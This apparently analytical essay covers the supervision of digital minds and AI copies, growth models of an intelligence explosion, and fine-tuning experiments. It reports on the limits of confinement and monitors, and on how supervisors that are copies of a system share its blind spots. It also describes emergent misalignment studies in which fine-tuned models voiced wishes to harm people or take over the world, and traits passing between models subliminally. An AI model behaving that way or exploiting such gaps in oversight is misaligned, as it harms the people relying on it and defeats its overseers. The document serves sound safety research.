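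In *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*, Karnofsky extends resets from single workers to whole communities. Digital people would live in a virtual environment, and whoever controlled its software could program it to reset the environment and everyone in it to an earlier state if certain things changed, such as who was in power or which religion was dominant. A dictator could use this to rule indefinitely, while a free society could use it to keep dictators out or permanently protect certain human rights. People outside could still shut down or alter the server, but Karnofsky notes that after a long period of space settlement it might be light-years away from anyone who wanted to.

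An automatic reset has a serious weakness even when its designers mean well, because it can't distinguish a corruption of values from a justified change of mind. If a society of 1700 had programmed one to preserve its values, the abolition of slavery might well have triggered it. Bostrom and Shulman suggest a procedure that leaves more room for judgment, in which an earlier saved state of a mind observes the effects of a later modification and approves or vetoes it. This seems better, but if the modification has made the mind much more capable, the earlier state is again a weaker supervisor trying to judge a stronger system.

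### Hanson's reply to Shulman

Hanson answered Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He accepts that creatures with shared values can coordinate better, but doubts that the gain is large or that shared values are easy to achieve. He argues that winning systems, both in evolution and in human organizations, enforce loyalty within small units such as a team or a firm and achieve much less of it across a nation. He suspects that Shulman thinks of a mind's values as a small file that can be stored once and used everywhere. If values are instead mixed in with everything else a mind knows, copies that adapt to different circumstances may come to want different things, and finding and removing those differences could take a lot of work.

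His other main objection concerns innovation. Copies that spend a long time on different tasks learn different things, and there may be no easy way to merge them into one mind that knows it all. An organization that keeps returning to one saved state has to choose a mind that is good on average, and it may lose to rivals who use the best specialist for each job. Hanson also thinks evolution has already made people about as loyal to their teams as is useful, so making them more loyal might weaken something else, such as mental agility.

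These arguments are strong against Shulman's prediction that superorganisms would come to dominate an unregulated economy, but weaker against his proposal for supervision. An inspection service needs many minds that do much the same job, and Hanson allows on Overcoming Bias that all the workers in some range of tasks might be copies of one intensively trained emulation, and would find it a little easier to agree on values. The loss of variety also matters less for inspectors than for inventors. But Hanson's point about the difficulty of detecting differences in values still applies to inspectors, since supervisors who can't detect them can't tell whether their resets are frequent enough.

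Hanson would rely mainly on property, contracts and trade. An emulation could agree to the terms of a copy's life before the copy existed, including that the life would end when the copy could no longer pay for it. His earlier *If Uploads Come First* argues that uploads would be less likely to revolt if they lived and worked among ordinary people. Short people could join together and kill all the tall people, he points out, but they don't, partly because some of their best friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart. This comparison assumes the groups have roughly similar abilities and need each other, which might not remain true of people and much faster minds.

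He also suggests holding every copy in a family responsible for what any one of them does, with insurance to spread the cost. Lenders could refuse to lend to an upload if another copy in its family had deliberately defaulted. Copies would then have a reason to watch one another, and human supervisors would have less to do. These penalties deter only minds that care about them. Bostrom and Shulman point out that group members willing to sacrifice themselves for the group won't fear individual punishment, so the law might have to penalize the group or whoever created it.

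### What a test of one copy reveals about the rest

Shulman writes of "exhaustive" testing, but no set of tests can cover everything a mind might do. Suppose a system goes seriously wrong in one run out of 10,000, where a run is one task by one copy. The chance that 1,000 checks all miss the fault is

(1 − 1/10,000)^1,000 ≈ 0.90.

Supervisors would therefore see a perfect record about nine times out of ten. If they then approved the system for a million runs, about 100 would go wrong. Even with 10,000 checks, they would miss the fault 37% of the time, and they would need about 30,000 to bring that down to 5%.

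Copying makes this many checks feasible because 30,000 copies can take the test at once. The bottleneck is then judging the results. If a person needs six minutes for each, 30,000 results take 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of one person's working time. That is reasonable for a system that will do a million tasks, but less so if a new version that needs the same checks arrives every few weeks.

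Checking a sample of real work also helps. If reviewers examine a random 5% of the million runs, or 50,000, they can expect to find about five of the 100 bad ones. The chance of finding none is only about 0.6%, provided they recognize a bad run. Sampling is a good way to learn that a fault exists, but it doesn't prevent the other 95 or so bad runs. That may be acceptable for invoice errors, which the company can correct later, but sampling doesn't help if one bad run can do permanent harm.

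The numbers are also reliable only if the tests resemble the real work. If a fault appears only in circumstances the tests leave out, even a million tests won't find it. Staged situations are meant to reduce this problem, but testers have to think of the right circumstances to stage.

A company that tests one copy of a digital mind learns about every other copy in the same state, whereas interviewing one human applicant tells it almost nothing about the next. Bostrom and Shulman note that a population of copies provides a large body of data for predicting how any one of them will behave. Karnofsky makes a similar point about social science. Researchers today struggle to find two groups of people who differ in only one respect, but with digital people they could give two copies different experiences and compare the results.

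The drawback is that any flaw the test missed would be present in every copy. Suppose careful vetting leaves a 1% chance that a guard is secretly disloyal. Among a thousand human guards, if each one's loyalty were independent of the others', about ten would be disloyal, and the other 990 would have a good chance of noticing. With a thousand copies of one vetted guard, there is a 99% chance that all are loyal and a 1% chance that none are. The expected number of disloyal guards is ten in both cases, but only the copies could plausibly all be disloyal at once. Bostrom and Shulman raise a related concern, that a psychological weakness in one copy would be present in the whole "copy clan".

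Mixing guards from several different minds reduces this risk. If three minds each had an independent 1% chance of hidden disloyalty, the chance that all three were disloyal would be one in a million. Supervisors would have to test three minds instead of one, which seems worth the extra work. But the chances may not be independent, because minds that came from the same training method or passed the same imperfect test could well have the same fault. Shulman's joint inspection teams get some of this protection because each side contributes copies of a mind that it chose for itself.

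### How the survey judged human and AI supervision

Sotala and Yampolskiy sort the technical proposals for controlling advanced AI into internal constraints, which concern the goals a system is designed to have, and external constraints, which limit what it can do. The main external constraint is confinement, which keeps a system in an environment with limited access to the outside world. Resets and test questions with known answers are also external constraints.

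They report a near-consensus that external constraints might buy time with less advanced systems but can't be relied on against a superintelligence. They still cautiously recommend confinement as a first line of defense. If confinement tools were cheap and easy to use, even a team that unexpectedly built a dangerous system might have some protection. But such a team might take basic precautions and believe it had done enough. Confinement also makes a system less useful, which gives its owner a reason to relax it, and one careful developer can't prevent another from skipping it.

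That verdict rests on argument, since nobody had a general AI to test in 2014, when they wrote the survey. The argument is fairly convincing about the extreme case, in which people guard something far more intelligent than themselves. It doesn't establish how much time the constraints would provide before then, which matters a great deal if supervisors can use that time to improve their methods.

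The survey also covers proposals for AI systems to supervise other AI systems. In one, by Stuart Armstrong, people check a system slightly more capable than themselves, that system checks a slightly more capable one, and so on up to a superintelligence. Armstrong admitted that a link in this chain might break or might misjudge the smarter system above it. If each of ten links judges correctly 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, all ten are right only about 60% of the time. Sotala and Yampolskiy object that the chain replaces the problem of building one safe AI with a possibly harder version involving many systems.

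Sotala and Yampolskiy are more favorable to a community of AI systems with similar abilities that police one another, because no member has to control a much smarter mind. Such a community might notice and stop a dangerous system faster than people could, so a takeoff too fast for human observers might be slow enough for AI ones. But this protects people only if most members have acceptable goals, so it fails if developers have made the same mistake in most of them. Sotala and Yampolskiy therefore treat mutual policing as a way of applying internal constraints, not as a substitute for them. In the long run, they put more hope in systems that learn human values.

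The fast supervisors could also be emulated human minds. The survey mentions uploading a research team and running it at high speed to give it more time to work on safety. The team's members would need to be extremely trustworthy because they might gain tremendous power. Nobody can yet emulate a person, so the idea doesn't help with present systems.

AI supervisors don't have to be perfect to save people a lot of work. Suppose that, in the example of the million runs with 100 bad ones, an AI supervisor flags 90% of the bad runs and wrongly flags 1% of the good ones. People then have to read about 10,100 runs instead of a million. They find 90 of the bad runs, and the other ten go unread. But if the supervisor is a copy of the system it supervises and has the same blind spot, it might flag none of the bad runs. People would still receive about 10,000 flagged runs, all of them good, and might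 conclude that the system was safe.

### The premises that need measuring

Shulman and Hanson have different expectations about how alike copies remain after they diverge, and neither measured it. Shulman thinks frequent resets would keep values stable. In 1994, Hanson expected a member of a million-copy family to try hard to be different from the others, and claimed that identical twins who grow up together differ more than those who grow up apart. An artificial system may have no such urge, and if its weights are fixed, only its inputs and stored notes can make it behave differently. Researchers can give the same test to copies with different histories and see how often the answers change. If long or unusual histories often change the answers, a test of the saved state is poor evidence about copies that have been working for weeks.

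The time needed for review is just as uncertain, and the number of reviewers is proportional to it. For 1,000 copies at 20 times human speed, a *q* of 0.5% requires 100 people and a *q* of 50% requires 10,000. To measure *q*, researchers would have to time the reviewers and also count the errors they miss, because a reviewer who skims can make *q* as low as they like.

Whether AI supervisors can be trusted is the hardest of the three to establish. Researchers can insert known faults into a system's work, count how many a supervisor catches, and check whether it tends to miss the same ones as the system it supervises. Experiments on AI-assisted supervision have started to provide such figures. But researchers can insert only faults they understand, so a good score is weaker evidence about work that no person can judge.

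## What growth models say about the speed of takeoff

Growth models try to put numbers on the speed of takeoff. One of the simplest is a relation that the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power here means the effort that goes into making a system more intelligent, which is narrower than Sotala's sense of the term. Recalcitrance is how much effort each gain in intelligence takes. Copying digital minds or speeding them up raises optimization power, because more minds or faster ones do more research in a month, and making them easier to modify lowers recalcitrance.

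According to *Superintelligence 6*, a reading-group guide to the chapter, Bostrom expects optimization power to rise once a system reaches human level, because success attracts money and researchers. He expects it to rise faster after the "crossover", when the system does most of the work of improving itself. He also thinks recalcitrance is likely to fall, because a single missing insight might be holding back an otherwise ready system, or its owner might buy far more hardware. Brain emulations would probably get easier to improve after the first human-level one, since researchers could then edit software instead of scanning more tissue. They would probably get harder to improve again once the obvious changes had been made. He concludes that a takeoff of minutes to years is likely, though he doesn't rule out one of decades.

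The guide's author was not convinced. If Google made its search engine 10% faster to use, and its staff spent 0.5% of their working hours searching, the company would save 0.05% of its time, so its next improvement would arrive only 1.0005 times as fast. An organization can therefore use its own product every day and still be very far from crossover. One participant added that developers would probably have used up the cheap hardware and the available text before reaching human level, so these could not then provide a sudden jump.

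Bostrom's relation is true by definition, so it predicts nothing until someone specifies how effort and resistance change as the system improves. More recent models specify these changes for software.

### The software feedback loop

In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask what would happen if AI systems could do all the work of AI research while the stock of computers stayed the same. Better software would let the same machines run more AI researchers, or smarter ones, who would then improve the software further.

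Eth and Davidson illustrate this with one AI researcher who writes a paper a month. Two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months, and if the one after that takes 18, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows down, which Eth and Davidson call a fizzle. But if the second doubling takes only three papers, two researchers finish it in a month and a half. If the number of papers keeps growing by half each time, every doubling takes 75% as long as the last, and the infinite series of doublings takes eight months in total. As in the speed explosion, progress accelerates only if the work needed for a doubling grows by less than a factor of two each time.

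The general version needs one parameter. Let *A* be software efficiency and *I* the research input accumulated so far, and suppose that

*A* = *I*^*r*

The returns to software research, *r*, are then the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative input doubles once. With fixed hardware, research effort is proportional to efficiency, so up to a constant

d*I*/d*t* = *A* = *I*^*r*

To double *A*, the researchers have to multiply *I* by 2^(1/*r*). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before, but the researchers now work twice as fast. The time it takes changes by a factor of

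2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^(1/*r* − 1)

This factor is about 0.89 when *r* is 1.2, so the doublings speed up, and about 1.35 when *r* is 0.7, so they slow down. The table shows how long 12 doublings take if the first takes a month. After 12 doublings, the same computers do 4,096 times as much research.

| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for 12 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 341 years |
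| 0.7 | 1.35 | 8.3 years |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 12 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 6.9 months |
| 1.4 | 0.82 | 5.0 months |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 3.4 months |

Nobody knows how many doublings separate human-level AI from superintelligence. If the number is fairly small, it matters little whether *r* is slightly below or slightly above 1. Twelve doublings take about 15 months when *r* is 0.95 and about 10 months when it is 1.05. The first doubling time matters just as much as *r*. If it were three months instead of one, every time in the table would triple.

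Ease of modification affects both the length of the first doubling and *r*. A mind that is easy to improve today has a short first doubling, while *r* describes whether it stays easy to improve after researchers have made the obvious changes. A mind could be very easy to modify and still have a low *r* if there were few good modifications to find.

### How researchers estimate r

Researchers can estimate *r* before AI takes over any research by comparing past growth in software efficiency with past growth in research effort. Eth and Davidson rely mainly on work by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. Epoch studied image recognition from 2012 to 2022, when the computing power needed to train a system to a given standard halved about every nine months. It estimated research effort from the number of people publishing on computer vision and deep learning. The median estimate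 of *r* was 1.4, with a 5th to 95th percentile range of 0.8 to 2.4. If the first doubling takes one month, 12 doublings take about three years at the low end of that range and about three months at the high end.

Epoch's central estimates of *r* for other fields were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for data efficiency in reinforcement learning, and 3.5 for programs that solve logical formulas. Most of these fields are only loosely related to modern AI. For large language models, Eth and Davidson could report only that a preliminary internal analysis at Epoch put *r* at least as high as for vision.

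Eth and Davidson then raise their estimates of *r* to about 1 to 4, because the data leave out improvements made after training and gains that give models new abilities, each of which might double *r*. They lower this range to about 0.5 to 2 because researchers made all the past discoveries while computing power was growing, and some may have depended on that growth. Both adjustments are judgments rather than measurements, and the final range covers almost every outcome in the table, from centuries to a few months. Eth and Davidson put the chance of accelerating progress under these conditions at 30% to 60%, which seems fair given such weak evidence.

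Progress could also be fast for a while when *r* is below 1. If the first doubling takes a month and *r* is 0.7, the first five doublings take about 300 days and make the software 32 times as efficient. Eth and Davidson consider this roughly comparable to a year of AI progress in the early 2020s, which also relied on more hardware and spending. The difference is that this progress would start from systems that can already automate AI research.

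Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, projects a similar pace without any feedback loop. The computing power available for running models was growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, and the efficiency of running a model of given ability by a factor of about ten. If both trends continued, the number of AI researchers the world could run would grow 25-fold every year, or double about every 11 weeks. Human research effort grows by less than 5% a year. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that once AI matches the human research workforce, a century's worth of technological progress could happen in less than a decade.

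Their efficiency figure relies partly on the price of reaching a given test score, which fell from $20 to about $0.04 per million tokens (fragments of words) in under three years. Prices also depend on competition, so they may overstate the technical gain. The estimate of 25-fold growth also assumes that hardware keeps expanding, so it isn't evidence of what the software loop would do alone.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also write that if technology moves ten times faster while people do not, it is as if everyone were awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. People, including supervisors, would have to make the same number of decisions about new technology with a tenth of the time to think about each.

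### Duplicated work

Ten researchers working for a month usually achieve less than one researcher working for ten months, because they get in each other's way or do the same work twice. Economists call this "stepping on toes". Suppose that doubling the number of researchers multiplies useful work by only 2^λ, where λ is less than 1. Estimates of *r* taken from human research already include this loss, so if AI researchers duplicate work to the same degree, the threshold stays at 1. The length of each doubling then changes by a factor of

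2^(λ(1/*r* − 1))

With λ at 0.5 and a first doubling that takes one month, 12 doublings take about nine months instead of seven months when *r* is 1.2, and about two and a half years instead of eight years when *r* is 0.7. Duplication therefore moves both fast and slow trajectories closer to steady exponential growth.

The threshold does rise if copies duplicate more work than people do. If twice as many human researchers produce 41% more useful work, but twice as many copies produce only 32% more, an *r* of 1.2 is no longer quite enough for progress to accelerate. Eth and Davidson expect copies to duplicate less work than people, because AI systems could share everything they learn and work from a common plan. But copies of one mind tend to have the same ideas, and someone would have to make sure they didn't all try the same one. Even moderate redundancy among copies could matter, because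 the difference between 41% and 32% is small.

### Computing power for experiments

AI researchers need computing power for experiments as well as for thinking. OpenAI used about 90% of its 2024 research and development computing power on experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model, according to estimates collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026).

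Suppose that researchers and computing power matter equally, and that *r* is 1.2 when both grow together. If the computers stay fixed and only the number of AI researchers doubles, research effort rises by a factor of about 1.41. Each doubling of efficiency still takes about 1.78 times as much research as the last, so each doubling takes 1.26 times as long as the one before. Progress therefore slows down, whereas it would have accelerated if computing power had grown too.

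Whether this happens depends on how large the experiments have to be. If more efficient software lets researchers train a given model with half the computing power, they can run twice as many experiments of that size on the same machines, which might cancel the shortage. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from experiments that used less than a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power. But if useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the newest model, each generation needs bigger ones, which use up the computing power saved.

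In their 2025 paper *Will compute bottlenecks prevent an intelligence explosion?*, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu used changes in the relative prices of researchers and computing power to estimate how well one can replace the other. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, now call the findings inconclusive, partly because it is unclear whether experiments have to grow along with the models. They suggest that AI companies could give teams random amounts of labor and computing power and compare the results. This would be expensive, so they also propose surveying research managers about how much faster they would progress with twice the staff, twice the computing power or both.

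High-quality data may also run short. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* argues that developers currently use human expertise to improve their data, a source that runs out once AI systems surpass the human level. AI systems would then have to produce better data themselves. According to the article, this would probably slow the feedback loop but not stop it.

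### The time it takes to retrain a model

Many improvements to AI software take effect only after developers train a new model, which makes retraining time the most measurable part of modifiability. Even the fastest AI researchers have to wait for a change that requires a 100-day training run, whereas a change made directly to a running mind takes effect at once.

Davidson examined this delay in a rough research note for Forethought, *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). In his central case without retraining, software has to double about five times before the pace of progress doubles, which corresponds to an *r* of 1.25 in the simple model above. With retraining, training runs also have to become twice as fast. Developers can do this by using one doubling of efficiency to train an equally capable model in half the time, instead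 of a better model in the same time. The pace then doubles after about six software doublings, as if *r* had fallen to 1.2. Acceleration continues but takes about 20% longer.

This calculation assumes that developers have been shortening their training runs as research sped up. Davidson's spreadsheet model instead starts with a sudden switch to full automation, when training still takes 100 days. In its main example, the software explosion takes 5 months if improvements apply instantly and 16 months if the AI has to be retrained. With an initial training run of 30 days, the explosion with retraining takes 10 months. Part of the delay occurs because the version with retraining spends half the computing power on training, leaving only half for research.

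With the same computers and returns to research, minds that developers can improve in place get through the explosion about three times as fast as minds that need 100-day training runs, which gives a rough idea of how much ease of modification could matter. Present systems are somewhere in between, because developers can also fine-tune a model or change its instructions and tools, but it is uncertain how much progress these quicker methods could support alone.

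Retraining does not prevent acceleration as long as training runs keep getting shorter. Eth and Davidson calculate the total training time if the first run takes two months. If each run is 10% shorter than the last, any number of runs would fit within 20 months, and if each is 25% shorter, they would fit within eight. Without any shortening, each run would take two months, however good the software became.

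Human review is harder to shorten than training. Suppose that *r* is 1.2, the first doubling takes a month and people spend two weeks on safety testing after every doubling. Twelve doublings then take about 12 months, compared with seven without the testing. The research for the twelfth doubling takes less than nine days, so testing takes up most of the time. The pressure to shorten the tests would therefore be greatest when the systems were changing fastest.

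### Whether present feedback can sustain itself

A feedback loop alone does not make progress explosive. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) gives the example of better computer chips, which have long powered better tools for designing chips. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask how strong the loop in AI research is. They call acceleration self-sustaining if AI progress would keep speeding up without any growth in human labor, computing power or other outside inputs.

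The paper measures ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. It estimates from past models that doubling software efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. It also estimates that software efficiency and research effort have both been growing about threefold a year, so the return to research is about 1. To keep up the pace, a 4.5-point gain must therefore double research effort, which means each point must raise research productivity by roughly 15%.

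Anthropic's engineers estimated in a 2026 survey that its Claude models made them four times as productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not established any productivity gain. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. At that rate, doubling software efficiency would increase research effort by only about 48%, and without outside growth each doubling would take about 35% longer than the last. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it appears to be getting stronger.

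They consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. It comes from people's impressions of their own work, and making engineers faster doesn't speed up experiments to the same degree. The survey was also about Claude Mythos Preview, which is not the model used to count the 16 points. These problems mostly suggest that the true feedback is weaker than 9%, which supports the conclusion.

The estimate of the return to research is weaker. The figure of 1 assumes that software efficiency grows threefold a year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list estimates of 2.5-fold and tenfold growth. With tenfold growth and everything else unchanged, the return would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7% per point, so a gain of 9% would be enough. If the engineers were only twice as productive, the gain would be about 4% per point, below even the lower threshold. The finding that feedback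 is too weak is therefore plausible but uncertain. In a research note published by METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI systems, two of the paper's authors call these calculations "very loose" and say that they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

The 9% is also an average over a period in which AI became much more useful to researchers, so the latest gains could be larger. One more point might matter more for a model that can run whole experiments than for one that could only complete lines of code. To detect this, researchers would need to measure the gain from each new model separately, but the published surveys don't allow that.

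Even if the loop crossed the threshold, the acceleration might not last. As under Amdahl's law, if AI can improve only the part of a program that uses half its resources, the whole program can become at most twice as efficient until someone improves the rest. Cunningham and colleagues call such a burst a "growth spurt". In *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, Cunningham and Shetty (2026) compare AI agents to robots that pick the low-hanging apples. An impressive series of early discoveries may not tell us much about how quickly the agents will make harder ones.

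Acceleration could also remain narrow. AI might become extremely good at making software more efficient, because efficiency can be tested quickly and clearly, but improve less at tasks where success is harder to judge. Such systems could improve themselves for some time without becoming superintelligent. Cunningham and colleagues think narrow acceleration is more likely than broad acceleration in the near term.

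A feedback loop that includes the wider economy would be stronger than the software loop alone. Better AI brings in revenue, which pays for more computers and data, and these improve AI further. In the extended model, such economic loops can produce acceleration even when the software loop can't. They take longer to work because they require building data centers.

### Beyond the observed range

All of these models have thresholds, and the thresholds are their most reliable results. Under the models' assumptions, full automation of AI research doesn't guarantee an explosion, and growing difficulty doesn't necessarily prevent one. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) similarly presents a model in which progress starts to amplify itself when the feedback outweighs the rising difficulty of research, not when AI reaches a particular level of intelligence. A test that measures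 only a system's capability therefore can't determine whether it has crossed that threshold.

The models are much less reliable as forecasts, because every estimate of *r* comes from research by people. A takeoff would involve different researchers, and far more of them, and probably a different balance between thinking and experiments. The equation *A* = *I*^*r* also has a constant *r*, but fixed hardware has some best possible software, and *r* must fall to zero as researchers approach it.

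The human brain gives a rough idea of how far away that limit might be. Eth and Davidson estimate that a person uses about 10^24 operations to learn from birth to adulthood, assuming the brain performs 10^15 operations per second. Davidson's spreadsheet assumes that the first AI able to automate AI research takes 10^29 operations to train. Its training efficiency would have to double about 17 times to match a human learner's. Estimates of the brain's computing power vary widely, and a brain starts with structure that evolution provided, so the true gap could be much smaller. But brains are not necessarily the best possible learners, so the limit could also be further away.

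The retraining estimates depend on whether developers can improve an existing model immediately, as Davidson's faster case assumes for many improvements. Experiments can test this assumption more directly. If such changes usually damage other abilities or cause unintended behavior, developers would have to spend much of the time they saved on testing and repairs.

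## Experiments on changing AI models

Researchers can modify a present-day model and measure the side effects. The most worrying results come from fine-tuning, where training a model on one narrow task has sometimes changed its behavior on unrelated subjects.

### Side effects of narrow training

In early 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Its answers expressed a willingness to harm people and a wish to take over the world, though none of the training examples did. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, where "misalignment" means behavior that conflicts with what people want from the model.

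Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the result at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice. They generated 6,000 questions in each of eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers to each. Models trained on the correct answers behaved normally. Those trained on wrong answers became broadly misaligned, slightly more so when the errors were subtle. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first. A developer who had tested that model only on questions about cars would have missed this broader misalignment.

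Mild misalignment appeared even when the training data was only partly bad, with wrong answers making up a quarter of the health data or three quarters of the code data.

Later work suggests the effect is less common than it first seemed. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, trained 12 open models on flawed code and compared them with the same models trained on sound code, because any fine-tuning can do some damage. They ran the experiment twice with different random seeds. Only two of the 12, each with more than 200 billion weights, became misaligned both times. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Schreiber and Goldstein also point out that the original rate of 20% came from eight questions chosen after the fact, while the rate on 48 questions registered in advance was 6%.

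Flawed code may only weakly trigger misalignment in smaller models. Wang and colleagues cite work by Turner and colleagues in which models with as few as 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes four models that all became misaligned after training on each of three sets of bad advice. One had been much better aligned than the others beforehand, but this did not meaningfully protect it.

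Stopping training early can help prevent misalignment. Schreiber and Goldstein saved each model repeatedly during 40 training steps and found that most of the learning came before the misalignment. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the task by step 8, when its other behavior was still normal. That behavior deteriorated sharply afterward. Across the seven runs that produced misalignment, stopping at the last safe point preserved 93% of the task performance on average. But that point ranged from step 8 to step 36, and for one model it moved from step 24 to step 12 when only the random seed changed. A developer would therefore have to test for side effects throughout training rather than rely on a fixed stopping point.

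In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) had less success with risky financial advice. They tried several schedules for how strongly each training step adjusts a 32-billion-weight model. None clearly reduced misalignment elsewhere while teaching the advice equally well. The subject may explain the difference, because bad financial advice is closer to harmful conduct in general than flawed code is. Schreiber and Goldstein also found the task and its side effect harder to separate with medical data.

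### Predicting and reversing the damage

Side effects would be less of a problem if developers could predict them. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, measured how close 822 test prompts were to the training data in a model's internal representations before fine-tuning. Prompts closer to the training data tended to get more harmful answers after fine-tuning, with an average correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and data. Changing the format of the training examples but not their content, for instance by turning medical advice into short computer functions, roughly halved the rate of misalignment.

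These results make the side effects much easier to understand, and a developer could use them to choose safer data or decide which behavior to test first. They don't yet allow precise prediction. Li and colleagues plotted averages for groups of up to 20 prompts, so a forecast for any single prompt may be much less accurate. The AI judge that scored harmfulness also agreed only moderately with human ratings.

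Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model that had learned from flawed code and trained it further on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its misaligned answers to 0.1%. Using a similar amount of correct health advice instead reduced them to 0.5%. However, the model repaired with health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one repaired with secure code. Training on an unrelated subject may therefore hide the broader misalignment without removing the model's tendency to write insecure code.

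Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, found a further reason for doubt. They trained a 14-billion-weight model alternately on bad and good financial advice. It recovered after only 40 good examples and then resisted a second round of bad advice. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and when the researchers made the lengths similar, most of the rapid recovery disappeared and they could misalign the model again. This shows that a superficial difference in the data can easily make a repair look better than it is, but it doesn't overturn the result from OpenAI, because they tested only one model, mainly on one subject.

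Some repairs also fail to prevent the behavior under other conditions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reviews several such repairs, including three that lowered the rate of misalignment but did not stop it from reappearing in response to particular prompts, some of them harmless. A supervisor who tested a repaired model without those prompts would conclude that the problem was gone.

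### Traits that pass between related models

A change to one model can also affect others that learn from it. In a 2025 experiment, Alex Cloud and colleagues told a "teacher" model to love cats, then had it continue sequences of random numbers. They kept only the numbers and used them to fine-tune a "student", which started as the same model without the instruction. When asked for its favorite animal, the student then chose cats more often than it had before the fine-tuning, an effect the researchers called subliminal learning.

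*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) argues that the effect is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by leaving the original weights fixed and training a small addition to them, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. Before training, a student model with seven billion weights mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers about favorite animals. After training on numbers generated by a teacher model that favored wolves, it mentioned them in 50.4% of answers at the rank with the strongest transfer. The share fell to 19.9% when the model's standing instructions differed from those used in training, and to 12.9% when it had none. The transfer disappeared with ordinary fine-tuning, which trains all the weights.

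By contrast, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer without LoRA, and also between models with different starting weights, training data, sizes and designs. The table gives their results for Pythia, a family of small models. It counts the students that ended up more likely to name the teacher's animal than every comparison student, which had learned from an unbiased teacher.

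| What the teacher and student shared | Students that beat every comparison student | Median gain among those students |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |

A shared origin therefore makes a large difference, but it is not necessary. Most of these models had only 160 million weights, while Nief and colleagues used a model with seven billion. This difference in size may be one reason the two groups disagree about LoRA. Neither group worked with a current frontier model.

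The mechanism is partly understood. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found that the instruction given to the teacher shifts the teacher's internal activity mainly in one direction, and that training on the numbers shifts the student in nearly the same direction. Reversing this shift in the student removed over half of the trait. For some models the signal can be very simple. Tang and colleagues generated artificial sequences that kept only how often the teacher used each number. These produced 40 to 92% of the original transfer in Pythia models, but only 5 to 36% in another family, OLMo.

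This matters for the plan, described earlier, of using trusted copies to supervise others. Copies with fixed weights don't pick up traits in this way from one another's messages, because the transfer requires training. But if supervisors train a vetted copy on the work of an unvetted sibling, it might acquire the sibling's bad habits even if they remove every visible trace of those habits from the training data. They would therefore need to test the copy again. Using data from an unrelated model would reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

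The new tests would also have to cover traits other than the one the supervisors were worried about. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a teacher's trait can shift different traits in the student, and that these effects form clusters. Preventing this transfer may be easier than detecting it. *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a method that limits how far a model can move from its original behavior early in fine-tuning. In models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights, this greatly reduced unwanted transfer and preserved much of the improvement on the intended task.

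### Steering a model from the inside

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called activations. Researchers can look for a pattern in them that goes with a character trait. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains one method, persona vectors, which starts from a plain-language description of a trait. The researcher collects activations from answers that show the trait and from answers that don't, and calculates

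*v* = average activations with the trait − average activations without it.

Adding α*v* to the activations while the model is running strengthens the trait if α is positive and weakens it if α is negative. The weights don't change, so an operator can switch the adjustment off. An operator can also use *v* to monitor the trait, by measuring how far the model's activations point in its direction.

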